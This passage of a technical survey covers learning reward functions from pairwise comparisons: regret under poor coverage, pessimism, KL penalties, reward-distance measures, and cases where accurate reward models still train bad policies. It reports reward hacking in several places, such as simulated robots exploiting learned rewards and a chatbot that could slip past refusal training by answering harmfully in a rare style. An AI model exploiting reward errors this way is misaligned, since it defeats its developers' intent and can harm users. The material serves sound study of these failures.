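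The greedy choice, the option with the highest learned utility, is then option 1. Its true utility is −0.9, while option 4's is 0.1, so the regret is 1. If the person answers correctly, the learned first weight is −1.46 and the greedy choice is option 4. The expected regret is therefore about 0.27 for large n, and it doesn't shrink as n grows. Zhu and colleagues prove only a lower bound of 0.1. Their proof also requires the second weight to be below 0.5, but this is unnecessary because option 1 beats option 4 whenever the first weight is positive.

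The example works because the data include only one comparison of options 2 and 3, however many comparisons there are in total. With 11 comparisons of that pair, the probability of a misleading majority would fall to about 5%. But when there are far more options than comparisons, as with the possible replies of a language model, most options appear once or never.

### What the usual measures show

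When n = 10,000 and the answer is misleading, the learned weights are about (1.36, 0.10, −1.46). They misorder only options 2 and 3, which are compared in 1 of the 10,000 sampled pairs, so e1 on the sampled distribution is 0.01%. A test on new pairs drawn in the same proportions would almost certainly not reveal the mistake.

The error in the first weight also has little effect on the covariance seminorm. The first attribute varied in only one comparison, so the error of 2.36 adds 2.36²/10,000 to the squared seminorm. By itself, this error gives a seminorm of 0.024, about as much as the ordinary sampling error in the second weight contributes. Both contributions and the bound on the seminorm for maximum likelihood shrink as 1/√n, so the bound holds for every n.

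The estimation error e2 does reflect the problem. With p = 2, it stays at about 11 as n grows. But half of it comes from the third weight, which is also wrong by 2.36 and does not affect the choice, because all four options have 0 on the third attribute.

### Scoring options by their worst case

Zhu and colleagues propose pessimistic maximum likelihood, which rates an option highly only if the data support the rating. The learner first finds the maximum likelihood weights ŵ. It then forms a confidence set of all weights within distance r of ŵ in the covariance seminorm, with r large enough that the set probably contains the true weights. It scores each option by its lowest utility under any weights in the set, and picks the option with the highest score.

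For an option with attributes x, the score is

ŵ·(x − v) − r·‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(x − v)‖₂,

where v is the attribute vector of a reference option and λ, as before, makes the matrix invertible. The first term is the learned margin over the reference option. The second is a penalty for how poorly the comparisons cover that difference, and it uses the same quantity as the rule of Zhu and colleagues for choosing the next question. If the learner picks an option for each of many prompts, x becomes the average attribute vector of its picks.

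Take option 3 as the reference, so v = 0, and leave out λ and the unused third attribute. With n = 10,000, the radius must be at least 0.024 to include the true weights. For r = 0.03 the scores after a misleading answer are:

| Option | Learned utility | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The learner now picks option 4, although nobody has compared it with another option. Options 4 and 3 differ by (0, 1, 0), as options 1 and 2 do, so the 9,999 comparisons of options 1 and 2 also show how much better option 4 is than option 3. Only one answer supports the high ratings of options 1 and 2, and the penalty cancels those ratings.

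A larger radius makes the learner more cautious. Once r exceeds the learned utility of option 4, about 0.1, the learner picks option 3 and loses 0.1. The radius in the theorem is very large because the curvature constant γ is only 0.0035 here. Even if the unspecified constant C is 1, the radius for 95% confidence stays above 0.1 until n reaches about 50 million. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why pessimism works than for choosing the size of the penalty.

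### Covering the best option

Theorem 3.2 bounds the regret of the pessimistic choice. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ C·√((m + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(x* − v)‖₂.

The square root, with its constant, is the radius of the confidence set, and B is the limit on the length of the weights. The last factor, the coverage term, measures how well the comparisons cover the difference between the best option and the reference option. In the example, it is about 1 for option 4 and about 100 for option 1. The bound contains only the term for option 4, so it shrinks as 1/√n.

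The proof assumes that the confidence set contains the true weights. The chosen option's true utility is then at least its worst-case score, which is at least as high as the best option's because the learner picked the option with the highest worst-case score. The regret is therefore at most the gap between the best option's true utility and its worst-case score, and this gap is at most twice the radius times the coverage term. The same argument works with any other option in place of the best one. If the comparisons cover the best flat poorly but the second-best flat well, the learner will do nearly as well as if it had picked the second-best.

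A greedy learner needs much broader coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains that its guarantees require good coverage of every candidate, because an error on any one of them could lead the learner to choose it. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves regret bounds for pessimistic and greedy learners when people give numerical ratings instead of choices. If the learned utilities have a root mean square error of 0.01, the best option accounts for half the ratings, and the rarest candidate accounts for 1 in 10,000, the bound is 0.02 for a pessimistic learner and 2 for a greedy one.

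Every method depends on coverage to some extent. Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.10 that if the coverage term can be as large as Λ, every method has a regret of at least order Λ√(m/n) in some case. Pessimistic maximum likelihood achieves this order. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also proves a lower bound that depends on coverage for any method that learns only from comparisons of a language model's original replies.

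### Choosing the reference option

Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so a worst case has to be measured relative to a reference, v. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the attributes that appear most often in the data as v. In their example, this rule of thumb removes the benefit of pessimism. Option 2 appears in every comparison, so it becomes the reference option and scores 0. Option 1 differs from it only in the well-measured second attribute and scores 0.07. Options 3 and 4 now have a penalty of 3, which puts them well below zero.

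The learner therefore picks option 1 and has a regret of 1, even when the single answer about options 2 and 3 is correct. Theorem 3.2 still holds, but the coverage term for option 4 is now about 100, so the bound is useless. A pessimistic learner stays close to its reference option unless the data clearly favour something else, so the reference should be an option already known to be acceptable, which a common option may not be.

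### Low average error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low error on the training distribution guarantees low regret, whatever method produced the learned utility. Lukas Fluri explains in a summary for the online forum LessWrong that they call a distribution safe for an error ε and a regret L if every learned utility with an error of at most ε leads to a regret below L. The error is the average absolute difference between the learned and true utilities of an option, divided by the range of the true utility. Regret ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the regret of the worst policy.

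This error differs from both e1 and e2. It averages over single options instead of pairs, it measures the size of each mistake, not only whether the order is wrong, and it doesn't involve the weights. Adding 0.1 to the learned utility of every flat leaves e1 at zero but gives an error of 0.1 if the true utilities range from 0 to 1. Fluri and colleagues also show that many common training losses are small whenever this error is small, so their examples of failure also apply to learners that train on comparisons, though their guarantees may not.

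Every distribution that includes all options is safe if the average error ε is small enough. For a choice from one fixed set, their condition reduces to ε < pL/√2, where p is the share of the rarest option in the data and L is the permitted regret. With 1,000 equally common flats and a permitted regret of 0.1, the average error must be below 0.007% of the range. They prove that the general condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. A language model's rarest possible replies have such small probabilities that no realistic amount of training would reach the required error.

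If ε is fixed instead, a distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and the options it chooses make up less than a fraction ε of the data. Suppose ε is 1% and the worst flat makes up 0.9% of the data. A learned utility function can be exactly right about every other flat but rate the worst one slightly above the best. Its average error is then just over 0.9% of the range, within the 1% limit, but a program that uses it to choose a flat picks the worst one.

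Sometimes no distribution is safe. If there are 101 very bad flats, at least one must make up less than 1% of the data, however a developer collects it. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers come in many styles, such as different languages or text with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data can't contain many examples of each. A reward model could rate one rare style highly with almost no increase in its training error, and the chatbot could then learn to use that style.

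Fluri and colleagues also prove that a set of linear inequalities describes exactly which distributions are safe when nothing limits the optimisation. With only two flats, a distribution is safe if each flat makes up more than a fraction ε of the data. In general the inequalities depend on the true utility function, so a developer who doesn't know that function can't check them.

These are worst-case results, in which one bad learned utility is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if no real training method would produce it. In Theorem 3.9, by contrast, the standard method of maximum likelihood produces the bad weights 27% of the time. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and treats the results as only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

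### Penalties for leaving the original policy

When developers train a language model to maximise the learned utility, they usually subtract a penalty from it. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and a reference policy, which is usually the model before this training. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each reply's probability under the reference policy by e^(û/β), where û is the reply's learned utility, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Zhu and colleagues see such penalties as a practical substitute for pessimism, because the penalties keep the model near replies that the data cover.

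Fluri and colleagues prove that the penalty doesn't remove the problem. If the average error is small enough, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already optimal for the penalised objective. But for any fixed error and any fixed β, there are distributions that allow high regret. The same is true for Bradley–Terry comparisons of the reference policy's own replies if, for every prompt, some bad reply is improbable enough.

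Suppose the reference policy produces a terrible reply one time in a million. That reply has a true utility of 0, all others have a utility of 1, and β is 0.1. If the learned utility function is correct for all the other replies but assigns 2.84 to the terrible one, the trained model produces the terrible reply 99% of the time. The average error under the reference policy is less than 0.0003% of the true utility range. Comparisons would hardly reveal the error, since only about 2 pairs in a million include the terrible reply.

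In this example, the learned utility lies far outside the range of the true one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, 2025) assume that learned utilities lie between 0 and 1. With the penalty, any reply's probability can then grow by at most a factor of e^(1/β). With β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so the terrible reply's probability could never exceed 2.2%. They use this limit to prove that a learner can maximise the penalised objective without pessimism and still do well, provided the data cover the replies of the reference policy.

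The guarantee requires a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall in the penalised objective. Without the penalty, the number is generally proportional to 1/ε². However, with the penalty, the number also includes the factor (6/β)e^(2/β+1), which is about 120 for β = 1 and about 80 billion for β = 0.1, so the guarantee is of little use when the penalty is weak.

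Other results express the same dependence on coverage as a product. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) multiplies the reward model's training error by a coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from the training data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret by the product of the error on the labelled replies and a coverage factor. The error is bounded if utilities are, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so the method selects replies to label that keep it small.

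A developer can also stop the optimisation early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that optimising an imperfect reward function beyond some critical point often lowers the true reward, and derives a stopping rule that provably avoids this drop. It also derives a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward function is uncertain, which is the same idea as pessimism.

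### Errors that change the choice

Among flats A, B, C and D, C is the best choice for any weight on size between 1/3 and 0.8. The program therefore still picks C if it learns a weight of 0.5 instead of the flat-hunter's true weight of 0.7. If it learns a weight just above 0.8, it picks A and the flat-hunter loses 0.05 in utility, while a weight just below 1/3 makes it pick B, for a loss of 0.22.

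Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that finding the best option can be much easier than learning the rest. If the best option always leads the second-best by some minimum margin, the expected regret of the greedy choice falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, n. The corresponding bound for recovering the whole penalised policy falls only as 1/n. The comparisons must come from a fixed reference policy that can produce every option, a condition that the example in Theorem 3.9 does not meet.

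Kang's margin condition must hold for every candidate utility function, not just the true one. This is very restrictive if the weights vary continuously, because between weights that favour C and weights that favour A there are weights that make the two tie. The condition then fails unless the same flat is best under all the candidates. It can hold if the learner considers only a finite list of weights, none of which makes two flats tie for best.

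When there are many flats to choose from, the utility lost through an error in the weights depends on the trade-offs the flats offer. Suppose the available flats lie on a quarter circle, where the squares of size and quiet sum to 1. Any small change in the ratio of the weights then changes the choice slightly. If the true weight on size is 0.7, a learned weight of 0.6 lowers the flat-hunter's utility by 0.013 and a learned weight of 0.5 lowers it by 0.054, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

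If size and quiet sum to 1 in every flat, as in the city where larger flats are always less quiet, the program always picks either the largest flat or the quietest. Any learned weight on size above 0.5 gives the largest flat and no regret, while a weight of 0.49 gives the quietest flat and a regret of 0.4. That regret is close to the maximum for this error in the weights, because the error in a learned margin, and so the regret, can't exceed the ℓ1 distance between the true and learned weights, which is 0.42 here. Accurate weights therefore guarantee a good choice from any set of flats, but a low e1 does not.

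An error in the overall scale of the weights never changes a greedy choice, and neither does an error in the weight of an attribute that has the same value for every available option. (Under a KL penalty the scale does matter, because doubling the weights has the same effect as halving β.) In Zhu and colleagues' example, the first and third weights are both wrong by 2.36. Only the error in the first reduces the utility of the chosen option, by 1 unit, because the available options differ in the first attribute but not in the third.

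## Reward models that predict well and train bad policies

The failures in the previous section, which come from constructed examples and worst-case theorems, also happen with neural networks trained in the ordinary way. Even when a reward model orders 97% of new pairs correctly, a policy trained to maximise it can fail at its task nine times out of ten.

### Three simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of these failures in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used simulated tasks with known true reward functions. In Reacher, an arm has to reach a target; in Feeding, a robot has to feed a patient with a spoon; and in Itch Scratching, a robot has to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they recorded 324 attempts by an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They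 paired these attempts in all 52,326 possible ways and used the true reward function to label the better attempt in each pair. They fitted a neural network to these labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
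| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The new pairs came from 60 other attempts generated in the same way, so the prediction error e1 was between 2.4% and 7.2%.

A policy can also fail because its training went wrong, even if the reward function is good. Tien and colleagues checked for this by scoring both the failed and the successful policy with the learned reward function. In Reacher, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, although their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6, so the failure did not come from the policy training. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot has to run, the function learned from the full dataset scored the better policy higher, which means the policy training was at fault.

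More comparisons helped in some tasks. In Feeding, success rose from 6% to 60% as the number of pairs grew from 780 to 52,326. In Reacher, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Every pair comes from the same 324 attempts, so the data cover less behaviour than the number of pairs would suggest.

### Signed distance and other misleading attributes

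In Feeding, the true reward depends on the absolute distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward function favoured a low signed distance. The two distances are equal when the spoon is in front of the mouth, as it was in most recorded attempts, so the data gave little evidence about which one mattered. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, however, the absolute distance is 10 and the signed distance is −10. Optimising the learned reward therefore led the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The same problem arises in the city where larger flats are always noisier.

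Some errors came from distractors, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. One distractor in Reacher is the speed at which the joints turn. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recorded attempts, so the learned function gave it a small positive weight, and the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. If that weight were 0.01, a speed difference of 2 between two recorded attempts would change the margin by only 0.02, but a policy that raised the speed by 200 would gain 2 in learned reward.

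When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from Reacher one after another, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed, while accuracy on new pairs improved only slightly. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because distance to the mouth does matter there and the model used it wrongly. In Itch Scratching, the policy improved a lot once the reward model had an input that directly showed whether the robot had scratched the itch.

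Mistakes in the answers made the policies much worse, even though accuracy on new pairs stayed high. A simulated person who answered according to the Bradley–Terry model mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

The ℓ2 distance between weights is no better a test for neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with different parameters. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) instead compares the rewards that two functions assign, using a measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

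EPIC is designed for tasks with many steps. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The policy maximises the total reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. EPIC treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by:

- a positive scale factor;
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any bounded function of the state.

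Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Over a whole attempt, the discounted +γΦ from entering each state cancels the discounted −Φ from leaving it. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect.

The computation has two stages. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes potential shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

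Here S, S′ and A are independent random states and actions. The method then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. This distance is a pseudometric, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a pseudometric can be zero for two different functions.

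A person choosing a flat makes only one decision, so only the correlation matters. If size and quiet are uncorrelated and equally variable, the two kinds of distance compare as follows:

| Weights compared | ℓ2 distance | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) and (7, 3) | 6.9 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| (0.007, 0.003) and (−0.007, −0.003) | 0.015 | 1 |

The ℓ2 distance is largest for two sets of weights that always agree on which option is better, and smallest for two that always disagree. For linear utility functions, the correlation distance is half the covariance seminorm of the difference between the weights, once each set is scaled to a seminorm of 1. It therefore also depends on which options occur. When size and quiet have a correlation of 0.9, the distance falls from 0.19 to 0.05.

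Gleave and colleagues demonstrate this dependence in a maze with a reward function they call Mirage, which equals the true reward function except near one rarely visited state, where it gives too much reward. Its EPIC distance from the truth was 0.017 when measured on steps from a random policy, 0.00005 on steps from an expert, and 0.40 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage earned a true reward of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. In the same maze, a reward function learned from comparisons had a distance between 0.06 and 0.10, and policies trained on it earned −5.6. Policies trained on it also did well in a second maze with the wall in another place.

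Tien and colleagues found that EPIC can miss the same errors as test accuracy. On the recorded attempts in Feeding, reward functions learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward by EPIC distance than those learned from error-free answers (0.136 against 0.165). On the steps that policies took during their own training, the rewards learned from noisy answers were further away (0.164 against 0.130). Another problem, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is that EPIC's first stage evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they can be inaccurate.

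*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of measures that also ignores a third kind of difference, in how rewards are spread over an action's possible outcomes when the average reward is the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 0.5 for both, so STARC treats them as equivalent. EPIC does not, because the probabilities may differ in another environment. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions put all policies in the same order.

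To compare two reward functions, one STARC measure first replaces each reward with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′, where V is the expected total reward from a state under some fixed policy. It then divides each resulting function by its norm and takes the distance between the two. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for this measure and 0.78 for EPIC.

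Both measures need the true reward function or a trusted substitute. STARC also depends on how the environment responds to actions, and estimates of the STARC distance from samples can be inaccurate. In a continuous version of Reacher, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90 instead of 0, though still well below the 1.71 for opposite ones.

### Accuracy and reward variance in language models

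For language models, the usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on a benchmark of reply pairs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee fast training. In policy-gradient training, a language model generates replies and becomes more likely to produce those with above-average rewards. If all its likely replies get nearly the same reward, it learns very slowly.

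Razin and colleagues measure how much a reward model's scores vary across the language model's own replies to a prompt, which they call the reward variance. Suppose two replies are equally likely. One reward model gives them 0.50 and 0.51, and another gives them 0 and 1. Both rank the replies the same way, but the variances are 0.000025 and 0.25. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least on the order of one over the cube root of the average variance across prompts. This lower bound is about 22 times as high for the first reward model. Rescaling its rewards may not help, because a reward model can give very different rewards to unlikely replies and nearly equal rewards to likely ones.

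A reward model that orders nearly all pairs wrongly can provably train a simplified policy faster than a perfectly accurate reward model can, if it scores one good reply far above all the others.

To test the theory, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to comparisons labelled using that true reward, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the language model. A sixth kept the order of the true rewards but narrowed the gaps between them. They put all of these on a common scale. The table shows the true reward and four of the six models.

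| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on own replies | Accuracy on other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the language model | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own replies, and −0.51 with accuracy on other replies. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

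The negative correlations are weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because one of the six was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The reported rank correlations imply that the reward model with half its pairs from the language model raised the true reward most, and the one with none raised it least. Among the five fitted reward models, accuracy on the language model's own replies then has a rank correlation of +0.6 with the gain, so the more accurate models tended to produce larger gains, though five models are very few.

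For the first couple of passes, training on some learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, so exact recovery did not give the fastest early gains. With longer training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse. In a second experiment with public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained.

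### When benchmark accuracy predicts quality

Accuracy predicts performance much better when the reward model only has to choose among finished replies. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four. The team then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies from a fixed language model, on tests that included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87.

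This use closely resembles the benchmark, since in both the reward model picks the best of a few replies that it did not help produce. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all raised this average to around 60, provided they matched the training set-up, while very poor reward models gave worse results. Results were much worse, even for some of the highest scorers, when the reward model was built on a different base model from the one being trained. They were also much worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. The benchmark scores did not predict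 these failures, and neither did scores on other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the high scorer directly.

An accurate reward model can still train a good policy. A reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series came first on RewardBench 2, with a score of 84.1%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that language models trained with the new series did better than those trained with the previous best reward model of similar size. But a comparison of so few reward models can't show that accuracy caused the improvement.

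### Gathering comparisons during training

A developer could reply that the reward model only needs to be right about what the policy is doing now. If the robot starts moving the spoon behind the patient's head, people can compare those attempts with better ones, and the next reward model will penalise the movement. This requires good predictions on a changing set of pairs, but not the true weights. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that developers of language models increasingly retrain reward models this way instead of training them once.

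The evidence is mixed. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled 10 attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with earlier attempts, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had a very low test error, but the policy still performed badly.

Choosing more informative pairs from old recordings is not a reliable substitute. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) designed grid-world tasks with misleading cues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that becomes still whenever the agent stops, whether at the goal or elsewhere. Two standard methods of choosing pairs were often statistically indistinguishable from ordinary preference learning. A method that sorted whole attempts into a ranking usually did better, but with only five runs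 per task, the evidence is not strong.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports better results from learning a correction to a reward function written by a person. In one task, the original function rewards a high average speed on a motorway, so self-driving cars block the slip road to keep other vehicles out. In each round, the method compares attempts by the current policy with attempts by a reference policy, then updates the correction.

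A comparison doesn't determine whether to raise the reward of the better attempt or lower that of the worse one. The method favours lowering it, assuming that people's mistakes usually make rewards too high. It also avoids changing rewards where the original function already ranks the pair correctly. In four simulated tasks, it matched or beat all the alternatives with the comparisons available. Without these two biases, it was less stable and earned less true reward.

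When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned a reward function from scratch with fresh comparisons, the policy's performance often fluctuated or got worse as they added comparisons. Small changes in the learned reward caused large changes in the policy. Without access to the true reward, a developer might not know which round to stop at.

Even when the policy trained alongside a reward function does well, the final reward function may be useless for training a new policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the learned reward function and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, with the number of comparisons fixed, training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the new policies worse.

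McKinney and colleagues suspect that the longer training filled the data with good attempts. A new policy starts out clumsy, and such data contain little information about how to reward clumsy behaviour. If the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of a few attributes, comparisons of good attempts could still determine the weights, as long as those attempts differed in every direction of the attribute space. A neural network, however, can fit the good attempts and assign almost any reward to other behaviour.

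In a small two-room grid world, averaging five reward networks solved the problem. The original policies did about equally well with one network or five. With one network, many of the new policies did much worse than the originals, but with five, they all did at least as well. Individual networks sometimes gave high rewards by chance in the room the original policy seldom visited, and averaging reduced these rewards.

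Gleave and colleagues had found a similar failure with two reward functions learned from demonstrations. The policies trained alongside them earned −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the same reward functions earned −27.3 and −30.7.

New comparisons are therefore most useful to a developer who needs one policy for one environment and can keep collecting them. Reusing the reward function to train another policy is riskier, though it sometimes works. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired reward functions and got near-optimal results in traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. But the insulin policy got worse with much longer training, so they recommend training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used.
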